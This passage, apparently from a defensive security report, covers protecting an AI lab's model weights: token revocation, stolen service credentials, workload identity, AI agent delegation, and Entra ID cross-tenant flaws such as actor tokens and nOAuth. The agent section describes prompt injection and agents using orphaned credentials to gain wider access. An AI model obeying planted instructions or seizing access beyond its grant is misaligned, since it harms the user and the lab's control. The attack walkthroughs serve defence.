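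Microsoft lists five events that Entra ID sends to services such as Exchange Online:

- an administrator deletes or disables the account;
- somebody changes or resets the password;
- somebody turns on multi-factor authentication for the user;
- an administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens;
- Microsoft's detection software rates the user as high risk (SharePoint Online doesn't support this one).

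Suppose Larkfield revokes Ines's refresh tokens while her mail program holds an access token with many hours left. Exchange Online receives the revocation event, rejects the access token the next time the program presents it, and returns a message called a claim challenge. The program must be able to handle this message, because otherwise it would keep presenting the same unexpired token. It then goes back to Entra ID, which rechecks the access rules and makes Ines sign in.

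The service itself can also check the network address. If Larkfield allows access only from its own address ranges, Exchange keeps a copy of that rule and immediately refuses requests from anywhere else. This can stop a thief before anyone knows about the theft. However, it works only for rules written as address ranges, and stops working if there are more than 5,000 ranges in total. By default, there is an exception for networks that send sign-in traffic and application traffic by different routes. If traffic reaches Entra ID from an allowed address but reaches the application from one that isn't allowed, Entra ID issues a one-hour token that lets the application skip the address check. A stricter mode removes this exception.

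Events can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Changes to access rules and group membership can take up to a day, so an employee removed from the group that can open a folder of training notes might still have access until the next day. To end access sooner, an administrator also has to revoke the employee's sessions. Even after losing access, the employee might be able to keep a shared document open until they close it or, under some rules, for up to an hour.

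Because relying parties can now reject a token at any time, Microsoft gives programs that support the system access tokens lasting up to 28 hours. It argues that this makes applications more stable without weakening security. Office 365 for IT Pros doubts that longer lifetimes are necessarily good. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* refuses all requests to extend its one-hour tokens, because staff couldn't cut off a stolen eight-hour token before it expired. The ministry is right about tokens that nobody can revoke. For revocable tokens, the NIST draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid allows lifetimes longer than its usual hour but warns that revocation works only if there is also some way to detect the theft.

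### Shared Signals

Continuous access evaluation connects Microsoft's provider mainly to Microsoft's own services. To connect systems from different companies, the OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body, approved three final specifications that September. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends security events to another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to a session, such as when it is revoked or a device stops complying with company rules. The third, RISC, covers changes to an account, such as a compromised password. Tulshibagwale (2025), in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*, writes that the work took more than six years.

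The sender and receiver first agree on which event types to exchange and how to deliver them. The sender then transmits each event as a signed token. If Larkfield's device-management system finds malware on Ines's laptop, it can send a device event to the identity provider, which ends her session there and sends a session-revoked event to the code repository. The repository verifies the signature, finds her account and deletes its own session, which would otherwise have lasted up to 12 hours. The standards define the message but let the receiver decide how to respond, so a repository could log the event and do nothing else.

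Products from different companies also have to implement the details the same way. The OpenID Foundation was preparing a profile for this purpose when reviewers asked for changes. On 15 September, the working group decided to revise it and restart the reviews, which take 75 days in total, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). A final version is therefore unlikely before December.

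### How long a stolen token works

Suppose a thief copies one of Ines's access tokens just after the provider issues it and uses it from his own computer. In some cases he also has her refresh token. Larkfield either never notices the theft or revokes her sessions two hours later, in which case the revocation event takes the full 15 minutes to reach the relying party.

| Arrangement | Access token only, never noticed | Access token only, revoked after 2 hours | Refresh token too, revoked after 2 hours |
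|---|---|---|---|
| Plain token, 1 hour | 1 h | 1 h | Up to 3 h |
| Plain token, 24 hours | 24 h | 24 h | Up to 26 h |
| Continuously evaluated token, 28 hours | 28 h | 2 h 15 min | 2 h 15 min |
| Device-bound token, proof with every request | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A thief with the refresh token can get a new access token just before the revocation, and a plain one then works for its full lifetime. The continuously evaluated token is clearly better in that case. If he has only the access token, the plain one-hour token is better unless Larkfield reacts within 45 minutes. For thefts at random points in a token's life, the one-hour token gives him 30 minutes on average, and Larkfield would have to react within about 15 minutes to match that. The case for 28-hour tokens therefore depends on fast detection, or on an address rule that stops the thief at once.

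A delay of a couple of hours in revoking a session may be too long for a lab. A one-terabyte file takes 2 hours and 13 minutes to copy at one gigabit per second, so a thief with a session on the weight store could finish just before the revocation took effect.

The zeros in the bottom row apply to DPoP and certificate-bound tokens, provided the refresh token has the same protection. Under DBSC, a stolen cookie works until its next refresh, or ten minutes in the example above. Under Microsoft's token protection, a thief can't use a stolen refresh token, but one of the first three rows still applies to a stolen access token.

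### Where these defences fail

The zeros also hold only if the thief works from his own computer. Malware on Ines's laptop can open a hidden browser window and use her session there, as text/plain points out, and the TPM signs whatever her browser submits. Binding still hinders criminals who steal cookies from thousands of machines and sell them. It is less effective against an intelligence service interested in one lab, which can operate through one researcher's laptop. However, the intruder can then work only while the laptop is on, and the lab's monitoring software may detect him.

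Under DBSC, the website receives a public key but no evidence of what hardware holds the private key, so malware already on the device when Ines signs in could in principle register a key of its own. Google is working on a way to tie a new session to a key that the site already trusts, such as one in a hardware security key. A caller who talks an employee through a fake sign-in page has the same advantage as malware already on the device, because he completes the sign-in himself and the provider ties the new session to his device.

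Revocation fails wherever a relying party or program doesn't take part in it. Microsoft acknowledges that Azure DevOps, its code-hosting service, could take up to an hour to detect a deleted account before it adopted continuous access evaluation. Continuous access evaluation doesn't support guest accounts, which labs often give to outside collaborators. Graslie warns in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that a delay in revocation can leave responders watching a mailbox while data continues to leave it.

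Software that runs without a browser can't use DBSC. It can use certificates or DPoP, but if a supplier stores the private key on the same server as an integration token, one intruder may steal both, so the key should be kept in hardware. Early withdrawal of access also covers fewer cases for programs than for people. According to Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026), Microsoft can cut off a disabled, deleted or high-risk program within minutes instead of the usual 60 to 90, but only at Microsoft Graph, its main data interface, and only if the program has declared that it supports the feature. Licensing limits also apply. An administrator who tested the feature for michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* saw behaviour that the documentation ruled out, and suspected a missing licence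 that the documentation didn't mention. Larkfield should disable a test program and time the cutoff before relying on it.

An attacker who controls the identity provider can defeat both remedies. Under DPoP, the provider ties a token to whatever key the requesting program presents, so the attacker can create a key pair on his own computer, have the provider issue a token for an account that can read the weight store, and sign valid proofs. He can also stop the provider from sending events about the accounts he uses.

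The remedy for forged tokens also works here. The weight store can keep its own record of the keys on the dozen readers' laptops and accept only tokens tied to one of those keys. But the provider's administrators must also be unable to install software on the laptops, since an attacker with their powers could otherwise use a reader's key on the laptop itself.

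## Service accounts, API keys and machine identities outside single sign-on, 2023–2026

Single sign-on needs a person with a browser. Larkfield's training job starts at three in the morning, when nobody is there to touch a security key, and runs on several hundred machines that have to read its data from cloud storage. So the engineer who set up the job created an access key in the cloud account and saved it where the job could read it.

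A second factor would add little, because the job would have to keep it in the same place as the first. Engineers often set no expiry date on the key, because if it expired, the job would fail until somebody replaced it. When the engineer leaves, Larkfield disables his account at the identity provider, but the key still works because the cloud account issued it. His successors may not dare to delete it because they don't know which programs depend on it.

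People copy keys into code, notebooks and the build system, which compiles and tests the lab's software. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post about AI agents, warns that people often leave keys and tokens readable in configuration files and logs, and that API keys tend to give broad access.

### The four credentials Cloudflare did not replace

In October 2023, an intruder used a service account's saved password to steal session tokens from Okta's support system, and also obtained credentials belonging to Cloudflare. Cloudflare meant to replace all of its leaked credentials, which numbered in the thousands. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that it missed one service token and three service accounts because staff mistakenly believed these four were unused.

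| Credential | What it opened | What the intruder did |
|---|---|---|
| Token for Moveworks, an outside service | Remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian systems | Got through Cloudflare's gateway |
| Service account for Smartsheet, an outside application | Administrator rights in the bug database | Read tickets and wiki pages, then created ways back in |
| Service account for Bitbucket | The source code system | Viewed 120 of 11,904 code repositories |
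| Service account for an Amazon cloud environment | The systems behind Cloudflare's app marketplace | Entered, but had no route to customer data or the global network |

The intruder began testing the credentials on 14 November, four weeks after the theft. They failed to get into Cloudflare's Okta tenant and customer dashboard, but the next day they entered the wiki and the bug database. They searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token", and opened 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of more than two million tickets. Some of these covered replacing secrets, bypassing multi-factor authentication and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

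On 16 November, the attacker created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, so he could return if Cloudflare removed the service account. On 22 November, he installed remote-control software on the Atlassian server. He then copied 76 code repositories to that server, most of them about backups, remote access, identity and the running of the global network. Cloudflare could not confirm whether he had taken them out of the company, so it treated them as stolen.

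An automated alert exposed the attacker on 23 November, two minutes after he added the Smartsheet account to an administrators' group. Staff disabled that account 35 minutes later and the fake employee's account 48 minutes after that. The remote-control software stayed on the server until the following day. Replacing the four credentials in October would have kept him out, but by late November Cloudflare had to replace them and also find everything he had added.

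Prince and colleagues report that the attacker tried and failed to reach Cloudflare's build system, release system, internal metrics and a console server in a São Paulo data center that was not yet in use. They credit access controls, firewall rules and security keys with stopping him, and found no evidence that he reached the global network, customer databases or encryption keys. CrowdStrike, a security company that Cloudflare hired, independently examined the intrusion and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

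The repair effort was far larger than the damage. Cloudflare believed a state was behind the attack and feared that the stolen documents would help the attacker return. It replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. It also physically separated its test systems and replaced the São Paulo equipment, even though the manufacturers had inspected that equipment and found nothing. A large part of the technical staff worked on this from 27 November to 5 January.

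Cloudflare counted these unreplaced secrets itself. If "thousands" meant only 2,000, it had replaced 99.8 percent of the leaked credentials in October. Cloudflare is one company with an unusually capable security team, so we can't use its figure to estimate how many secrets other companies leave in place. But it suggests that a high replacement rate is the wrong target, because the intruder needed only the few credentials that remained. Staff should also have revoked any credentials they believed were unused, since revoking unused credentials would have broken nothing and they would have discovered any mistake within hours.

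### Midnight Blizzard and the test application

In the second case, the intruders used the identity of an application. On 12 January 2024, Microsoft detected a group it calls Midnight Blizzard in its corporate systems. The US and UK governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group had guessed the password of an account in an old test tenant, where nobody had turned on multi-factor authentication.

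The test tenant was useful to the group only because it gave access to an old test application with high privileges in Microsoft's corporate environment. An Entra ID application is registered in one home tenant. If an administrator of another tenant approves the application, it gains permissions there too. Anyone who can edit the home registration can usually add a new secret, sign in as the application and use its permissions in the other tenant.

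Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024) does not explain how the group took over the test application, but it describes what came next:

1. The group created more OAuth applications of its own.
2. It created a new user account in the corporate environment and used it to approve those applications.
3. It used the old test application to grant them a role called full_access_as_app, which lets an application open mailboxes in Exchange Online.
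4. The new applications signed in to Exchange Online as themselves and collected mail.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024) reported that the mailboxes included those of some of Microsoft's senior executives. The executives' passwords and security keys did not protect these mailboxes, because the applications did not sign in as the executives.

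*Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, points out that Microsoft did not specify which identity created the new applications, or in which tenant. Wiz assumes that the attackers used the test application to create them in the test tenant, to avoid the closer monitoring of the corporate one. If so, the test application must also have had permission to create and change applications.

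Microsoft says its current policy would require multi-factor authentication in a tenant like this one, which would probably have stopped the password guessing. I think the more serious mistake was leaving a test application with power over the corporate tenant, because anyone who took over the application another way would have had the same power. Microsoft also advises customers to review the privileges of every application, especially those of applications nobody recognizes or uses, and to limit any application that reads mail to the mailboxes it needs.

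The group sent its traffic through home internet connections that ordinary people also use and changed them constantly, so blocking IP addresses would not have helped much. Microsoft found the intrusion by examining how applications were using Exchange. A customer can also set an alert for when any application receives the full mailbox role, which should rarely happen.

### Removing the secrets from a training job

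Larkfield's training job relies on four stored secrets: the cloud storage key, a password for an internal dataset service, a login key that the launcher uses to start work on each machine, and an API key for an outside service that records the job's progress. Larkfield can remove the first three by having the platform that runs the job confirm the job's identity instead.

Workload identity federation replaces the cloud storage key. The cluster, the group of machines that runs Larkfield's jobs, has a signing key and acts as a small identity provider for programs. When the job starts, the cluster gives it a signed token that lasts ten minutes:

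```
{ "iss": "https://cluster.larkfield.example",
  "sub": "project:speech:job:nightly-training",
  "aud": "cloud-token-exchange",
  "iat": 1791342000,
  "exp": 1791342600 }
```

The job sends this token to the cloud provider's exchange service. The service verifies the signature with the cluster's public key and checks the issuer, audience and expiry time. It then looks for a trust rule that Larkfield has written in advance:

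```
if     iss = "https://cluster.larkfield.example"
and    sub = "project:speech:job:nightly-training"
then   grant the role "read-speech-data" for one hour
```

The job receives a cloud credential for that role, reads its data, and exchanges a fresh token for a new credential before the old one expires. A thief can still copy the credential, but it stops working within an hour, and the code contains no permanent key.

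Access now depends on the trust rule. If an engineer shortens the second line to "any subject that begins with project:", any job on the cluster can read the speech data. The mistake is worse with a build service that many companies share, because the service may sign every customer's tokens under the same issuer address. A rule that checks only the issuer and the audience would then accept a token from another customer's build, provided that customer knows which role to request. The rule has to name Larkfield's own repository and, for anything sensitive, the approved code branch.

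Larkfield can use SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, for the dataset service. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes SPIFFE as a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to workloads (running programs), and SPIRE as software that implements it. A SPIFFE identity looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://larkfield.example/speech/training`.

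A small SPIRE program called an agent (unrelated to AI agents) runs on each machine. It first proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a key in the machine's security chip. When the training job requests an identity, the agent uses the operating system to look up which user and program file the request came from. If these match an entry that Larkfield registered, the job gets a private key and a certificate, which is typically valid for about an hour. The dataset service has its own certificate, and each side checks the other's when they connect, so neither needs a password.

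To withdraw the launcher's login key, staff have to edit several hundred lists, because every training machine keeps its own list of the public keys it accepts. With short-lived certificates, each machine instead trusts a single certificate authority. The launcher creates a new key pair for each run, identifies itself to the authority with its platform token, and receives a certificate that lets it log in to one named account for 15 minutes. The machines check the authority's signature and the expiry time. A connection that is already open usually continues after the certificate expires, so Larkfield should also limit the length of connections.

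The progress-recording service accepts only an API key, so Larkfield keeps that key in a secret manager, a central store that encrypts secrets and releases them to approved programs. The job uses its platform token to fetch the key at startup, then holds the key only in memory. It therefore doesn't need a permanent password for the secret manager, which would be another stored secret. Larkfield can replace the key in one place and see which programs fetched it. The key can still leak if careless code prints it to a log.

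| Replacement | A rule written too broadly | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Workload identity federation | Any job on the cluster may take the role | Anyone who can start a job |
| SPIFFE | Any program run by the user "train" gets the identity, on any machine | Anyone who can run a program as that user |
| Short-lived certificates | The authority signs whatever account name the caller requests | Any approved caller, as an administrator |
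| Secret manager | Every job may read every secret | Whoever controls the least protected job |

The cluster, the SPIRE server and the certificate authority each have a signing key, and anyone who steals one can impersonate every program that depends on it. But Larkfield can keep these three keys in hardware modules, which it could not do with hundreds of copied passwords. As Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe, cloud providers usually supply the secure storage, while the customer remains responsible for its applications' secrets.

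Replacing stored secrets with short-lived, federated credentials would have helped Cloudflare more than Microsoft. Cloudflare's credentials were stolen in October and used in mid-November, by which time hour-long credentials would have expired. But two of the four belonged to outside services, and federation works only with services that support it. At Microsoft, Midnight Blizzard controlled an application whose permissions were far too broad. Removing the application's stored secret would have left those permissions in place, and someone who can edit an application's registration may be able to add a trust rule as easily as a secret.

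### Whose authority an AI agent carries

An AI agent is also a program that signs in to other systems, but it chooses its own steps. Larkfield can list the training job's permissions in advance because the job reads the same storage every night. When Ines asks an agent to fix a fault in the speech model's code, nobody knows beforehand which files it will open or which tools it will call. Booth and colleagues ask how an organization can give an agent only the access it needs without being able to fully predict what the agent will have to do.

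The quickest option is to let the agent use Ines's own session. The agent can then do anything she can, and the logs record its actions as hers. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. It advises organizations to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

Larkfield can record both identities through a token exchange. The agent presents proof of its own identity and a token showing that Ines has delegated the task. The provider returns a new token for the repository:

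```
{ "sub": "24817",
  "act": { "sub": "code-agent-5" },
  "aud": "code-repository",
  "scope": "read and propose changes: speech",
  "exp": 1791367500 }
```

The token's subject is still Ines, and the `act` field names the agent acting for her. The repository should allow only actions that both Ines's own permissions and the token's scope allow, and it should log both names. If the agent passes part of the work to a second agent, the next token can name the second agent and keep the first in a nested field. Permissions should shrink at each step, so the second agent might only be allowed to run tests. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that is meant to carry this information through a chain of people and agents.

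Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several people within a single task. This makes delegation harder to record. An agent that summarizes a project for Ines and a colleague might combine files that only one of them is allowed to read. The summary would then reveal too much to the other, even if the repository had approved each request correctly.

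A valid token also doesn't show that the agent is doing what Ines asked. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The agent signs in properly and uses permissions it has. Narrow permissions limit the damage, and so does a separate program, outside the model's control, that decides each access request by fixed rules.

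Asking Ines to approve every step an agent takes is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because she may start approving requests by reflex. NIST compares this to the flood of authentication prompts that leads people to approve a malicious sign-in. An agent's requests for more information can also turn into requests for her password. I would require her approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or releasing code.

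Agents also make forgotten credentials more dangerous. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still find orphaned credentials and use them to gain wider access. The first agent to search Larkfield's whole repository for a way to finish its task could find and use a key that had sat unnoticed in the code for three years.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST published Booth and colleagues' concept paper in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The paper, mostly a list of questions, proposed testing existing standards, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, in companies' own systems, and at first left out agents from untrusted outside sources. In March, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) answered a separate NIST request for information about securing AI agents. The group wrote that people expect identity systems that are still maturing to provide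 detailed control over agents.

The concept paper drew more than 600 responses. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity program, said most people who commented on standards preferred developing existing ones to starting again. NIST also decided to include consumers' agents, which are harder to manage because companies have little control over the agents their customers bring.

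On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. These appear to be the finished version of Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft, so the draft's limits on key and token lifetimes may have changed. The agent project is less advanced. On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, have minimal, temporary and revocable access, and leave a record it cannot alter.

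NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't yet satisfy every principle. It plans to build demonstrations with commercial products and then publish a practice guide. In November, the notice for Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, still described the demonstration project as planned. Labs deploying agents now therefore have sound general advice and several usable standards, but no tested NIST design to copy.

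Larkfield can still prepare to stop an agent that misbehaves. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop in May pointed out that isolating one machine may not be enough, because an agent can continue through other connected services. If the agent has its own identity, Larkfield can revoke the agent's tokens at every service without locking Ines out. Larkfield should also name a person responsible for each agent, and revoke the agent's access when that person leaves unless someone else takes responsibility for the agent.

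## Impersonation across customers of a cloud identity platform, 2023–2026

Between 2023 and 2025, security researchers described two flaws that let an attacker act as an employee of another organization from an Entra ID tenant the attacker had set up. Most attacks on single sign-on begin with theft or deception, such as a copied session or a phone call to a help desk, but these flaws required neither.

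### How a shared platform keeps its customers apart

Larkfield's tenant shares servers and software with many other Microsoft customers. Microsoft files each customer's users, groups and settings under a tenant ID, a long number that identifies the customer. Tenant isolation means that one customer can't read or change another's data without permission. It depends on the software checking tenant IDs at every request.

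Suppose a program presents a token and requests a list of Larkfield's administrators. The software receiving the request has to verify the token's signature and check which tenant the token came from against the tenant whose data was requested. It needs the second check because Entra ID signs tokens for many tenants with the same keys, so a token from an attacker's tenant also has a valid signature. The software can't refuse all outsiders, because customers invite each other's staff as guests. If a developer leaves the tenant comparison out of one interface, every tenant is exposed through it.

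### What actor tokens were for

Exchange Online sometimes needs data from another Microsoft service, such as a SharePoint file that Ines wants to attach to an email. The other service has to verify that the request comes from Exchange and identify the user it is for. Exchange did this with actor tokens, the internal tokens that Mollema came across while reviewing a company's mail setup.

A request with an actor token had two parts. Abridged, and with names in place of the long numbers, the version that exposed the flaw looked like this:

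```
outer part,    { "aud": "Azure AD Graph, tenant B",
unsigned         "iss": "Exchange Online, tenant B",
                 "nameid": "the user to act as",
                 "actortoken": the inner part }

inner part,    { "aud": "Azure AD Graph, tenant A",
signed by        "iss": "Entra ID, tenant A",
Entra ID         "nameid": "Exchange Online, tenant A",
                 "trustedfordelegation": "true",
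                 "exp": 24 hours after issue }
```

Entra ID signed only the inner part, which identified Exchange Online and let it act for others. Exchange wrote the unsigned outer part, which included the user's number. With a single inner part, Exchange could act as any user in the tenant for 24 hours without contacting Entra ID again, and nobody could revoke the token during that time.

Microsoft's servers could get such tokens, and a customer's administrator could also get one by adding a credential to the Exchange Online identity in his own tenant and requesting it. Mollema told the news site The Stack that this would have been trivial in a trial tenant for an attacker who knew the procedure.

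### The missing comparison

Mollema had assumed he would need to break into Exchange Online to cross from one tenant into another, because Microsoft holds a credential there that is valid for every tenant. According to his slides, he found on 12 July 2025 that actor tokens also worked on Azure AD Graph, an old interface that programs use to read and change an Entra ID directory.

Two days later, while writing his report to Microsoft, Mollema changed the tenant ID in the unsigned outer part of the token to that of a different tenant. He expected Azure AD Graph to reject the token, but it returned an error that the user did not exist. It had accepted the token and looked for the user in the other tenant, because it never compared the tenant ID in the outer part with the one in the signed part. When Mollema supplied the number of a real user there, he got that tenant's data. He could also act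 as a Global Administrator.

An attacker could have used this against Larkfield without breaking into any of its computers. By impersonating an ordinary user, he could have read the directory to learn which group can open the weight store, who belongs to that group and which access rules protect the store. He could then have impersonated a Global Administrator to create an account, add it to the group and register his own security key for it. When he signed in with this account, Entra ID would have issued a genuine token, which the weight store would have accepted.

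### What an attacker had to know about the target

The attacker needed the organization's tenant ID, which anyone can look up from its domain name, and the netId of one user in the tenant, an internal number that Microsoft uses to link accounts. Mollema describes three ways to get a netId.

Entra ID includes the number in the tokens it issues to users, so an attacker could read it from an expired token in an old log or screenshot. The attacker could also guess it, since Microsoft assigns these numbers in sequence. Mollema estimated that guessing would take minutes to hours for any tenant.

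The third way, through guest accounts, was the most powerful. When Larkfield invites a university researcher as a guest, Larkfield's directory stores the netId of her university account. Someone who can read that directory could therefore act as her in the university's tenant, read the guest list there and use it to reach the next organization. Each step took two requests. Mollema thought an attacker could have gathered the information needed to compromise most tenants in the world within minutes, and would soon have reached Microsoft's own tenant, because its consultants are guests at many customers. He tested the individual steps only in his own tenants, so this is a projection.

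Microsoft runs separate national clouds, for governments among others, with their own signing keys, so a token from the public cloud would most likely have failed there. Mollema couldn't test this because he had no access to a national cloud. He suspects the attack would have worked between two tenants of the same national cloud.

### Why access rules and logs did not help

Larkfield may use conditional access, Entra ID's system of access rules, to require a security key and a managed laptop for every administrator. Entra ID applies these rules when a user signs in. Here it had issued a token only to Exchange Online, and the attacker added the user's number afterwards, so no setting would have protected a customer.

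The victim's logs were almost as unhelpful. Entra ID did not log when it issued actor tokens, and any record would have been in the attacker's tenant. The attacker wrote the outer part of the token on his own computer, so that step left no record either. Azure AD Graph did not log individual requests for customers, so he could read a whole directory, including the recovery keys for encrypted laptops, without leaving a trace there.

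Changes usually left an entry in the victim's audit log that mistakenly combined the impersonated administrator's sign-in name with the display name of Exchange Online. Mollema and two other researchers published a search for such entries. It excludes changes to groups because some Microsoft products legitimately used actor tokens to make them, so it could miss an attacker who only added himself to a group.

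### The repair and the claim of no abuse

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Mollema reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| 15 July | He sends more details; Microsoft asks him to stop testing |
| 17 July | Microsoft installs a fix worldwide |
| 23 July | Microsoft confirms that it has resolved the issue |
| 6 August | Microsoft stops customers' credentials from obtaining actor tokens for Azure AD Graph |
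| 4 September | Microsoft publishes the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 |
| 17 September | Mollema publishes his account |

The Stack reported a severity of 9 out of 10 that September. The official record, MITRE's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), was last updated in February 2026 and now lists the maximum, 10. Under this rating, an attacker needs no existing privileges and no action by the victim. Microsoft does not explain the change in the record.

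Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's security response center told The Stack that the company had "found no evidence of abuse". SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise* attributes the same finding to Mollema, but Mollema's account cites Microsoft's internal telemetry, so both reports are based on a single check by Microsoft.

Microsoft may well have had internal records that customers couldn't see, but neither Gallagher's statement nor Mollema's account specifies which records the company searched or how far back those records went. The claim is more convincing for changes, which customers can partly check in their own audit logs, than for reading, which they can't check.

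### nOAuth and the email address

In the second case, Entra ID issued an accurate token and the application misread it. An application should identify a user by the issuer and subject identifier together, because nobody can change these. Many developers used the email address instead. In June 2023, the sign-in software company Descope showed why this is dangerous with Entra ID and named the flaw nOAuth.

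An administrator can enter any email address in a user's contact details, even one at a domain the organization doesn't own. Suppose Larkfield's staff use a project-planning website that offers Microsoft sign-in. An attacker creates a user in his own tenant, enters Ines's work email address and signs in to the website. The token correctly identifies his tenant as the issuer, but the website uses only the email address to identify the user, so it opens Ines's account. If the website merges accounts with matching email addresses, the attack works even if she has never used Microsoft sign-in there.

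Descope tested hundreds of websites and applications and found several that were vulnerable, including a design application with millions of monthly users. Two companies that supply sign-in services to other developers were merging accounts without checking who owned the email address, and both fixed this within days. Rapid7 (2023) reports that Grafana, a dashboard program that many engineering teams run themselves, had the same flaw when it accepted sign-ins from any tenant.

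Microsoft (2023) responded by leaving unverified email addresses out of the tokens for "most applications". According to Microsoft's *Migrate away from using email claims for user identification or authorization*, the main exception is applications that serve several tenants and had already received such addresses. The exception avoided locking out their users, but it meant that some of the applications most likely to be at risk kept the old behavior. Developers of newer applications can also turn the protection off.

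Woodruff of Semperis looked for applications that still had the flaw. Of 1,017 applications in Microsoft's gallery that used OpenID Connect, 104 let anyone sign up, and he tested those using one tenant as the victim and another as the attacker. He got into the victim's account at nine of them, including a personnel system. Some of the suppliers had security certifications, and some believed they had already fixed the flaw.

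In October and November 2025, Woodruff tested 38 more applications and found two vulnerable, bringing the total to 11 of 142, or about 8 percent. One of the two had permission to read and send its users' Microsoft email, so an attacker who got into an account there could send messages as the victim. Microsoft rated this report as moderate and closed it in December, but Woodruff still considers the flaw severe.

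The 8 percent is not a reliable estimate for all business software. In the first and larger round, Woodruff chose applications he could sign up for without going through a salesperson, and he says any estimate of the total is guesswork. The figure is still enough to show that a lab with a hundred outside applications can't assume they are all safe.

### The Homeland Security leak

On 28 October 2026, a website published the names, phone numbers, job titles and email groups of more than 40,000 employees of the US Department of Homeland Security. A hacking group called the Department of Peace claimed to have taken the data from the department's Okta sign-on service. Okta said it had no evidence that its systems had been compromised, and Reuters could not confirm the group's claim, according to The Korea Times' *Leak website releases data on thousands of US Homeland Security employees* (2026).

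There is no evidence here that isolation between tenants failed. ITPro's *A severe operational failure that places the physical safety of undercover personnel* reports that the group said it had used exposed user credentials, which would make this an ordinary login with stolen credentials. In November, Biometric Update's *DHS readies $100M identity access contract as Icepick leak exposes security stakes* still treated the method as an open question.

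The leak shows how much an intruder can learn from a directory without changing it. Biometric Update combined job titles, supervisors and group names to link employees to surveillance and undercover work. An attacker with an actor token could have read the same kind of information in any Entra ID tenant, and at Larkfield a group name would have identified the dozen people worth phishing.

### Who could have prevented each case

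| Case | Provider | Application's developer | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor tokens | Yes, by comparing two tenant IDs | No; outside applications received genuine tokens | No; no setting blocked the attack |
| nOAuth | Largely, by never sending unverified addresses | Yes, by using issuer and subject | Only by avoiding the application |
| Homeland Security leak | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly, if the group did use exposed credentials |

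A customer can test an application for nOAuth using two tenants of its own. The customer can also search for sign-ins that appear in the application's log but not in the log of its own Entra ID tenant. Woodruff warns that the two logs are hard to match because Entra ID's sign-in log omits the subject identifier, which the application should use to identify the user.

The two flaws also took very different amounts of time to repair. Microsoft closed the actor-token flaw for every customer three days after the report, because the mistake was in one place that Microsoft controlled. Woodruff was still finding applications with the nOAuth flaw 29 months after Descope disclosed it, because each developer has to correct its own code. This difference counts in favor of a central provider. But the three days don't include the exposure before the report, which began when Azure AD Graph first accepted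 such tokens. No date for that is public.

### What a second tenant would do for a lab

Suppose Larkfield moves the weight store to a second Entra ID tenant with its own administrators and laptops. This helps against many attacks, since neither a phished office administrator nor an intruder who controls the office domain has any power there. It would not have helped in early July 2025, when an attacker could have put the second tenant's ID into the outer part of the token as easily as the first one's.

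To protect its weights from a flaw in the platform, Larkfield needs a check that the platform doesn't perform. As with forged tokens, the weight store can have its own list of its readers' security keys, but here Larkfield must keep the list outside the tenant. The tenant's administrators also must not manage the store's machines. This is easy to get wrong on Microsoft's cloud, where a Global Administrator can take control of the organization's servers and storage, and so might read the weights without signing in to the store.

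Rob Demain of the security company e2e-assure, quoted by SecurityWeek, recommends spreading work over several cloud providers and a company's own servers. That limits how much one flaw can expose, but each added system brings its own flaws and needs people who understand it. This risk is only one of many factors in whether a lab should separate its model weights by tenant or by vendor.

An ordinary company can reasonably accept the risk of impersonation across customers and do nothing. Nobody has shown that an attacker used the actor-token flaw, no confirmed victim of nOAuth appears to be publicly known, and Microsoft fixed its part quickly. The main known counterexample is the 2023 intrusion, in which Microsoft's mail systems accepted a consumer key for work accounts.

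A lab that expects to be targeted by a state intelligence service has less reason to be reassured by the record, because such a service would try to keep a flaw like this secret and would need to use it only once to copy the weights. Checking a dozen security keys at the weight store is a small burden compared with losing the weights. Larkfield can test the arrangement by making a trusted colleague Global Administrator of both tenants for a day and asking her to try to read a dummy file in the store.

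## Stolen OAuth integration tokens, 2025–2026

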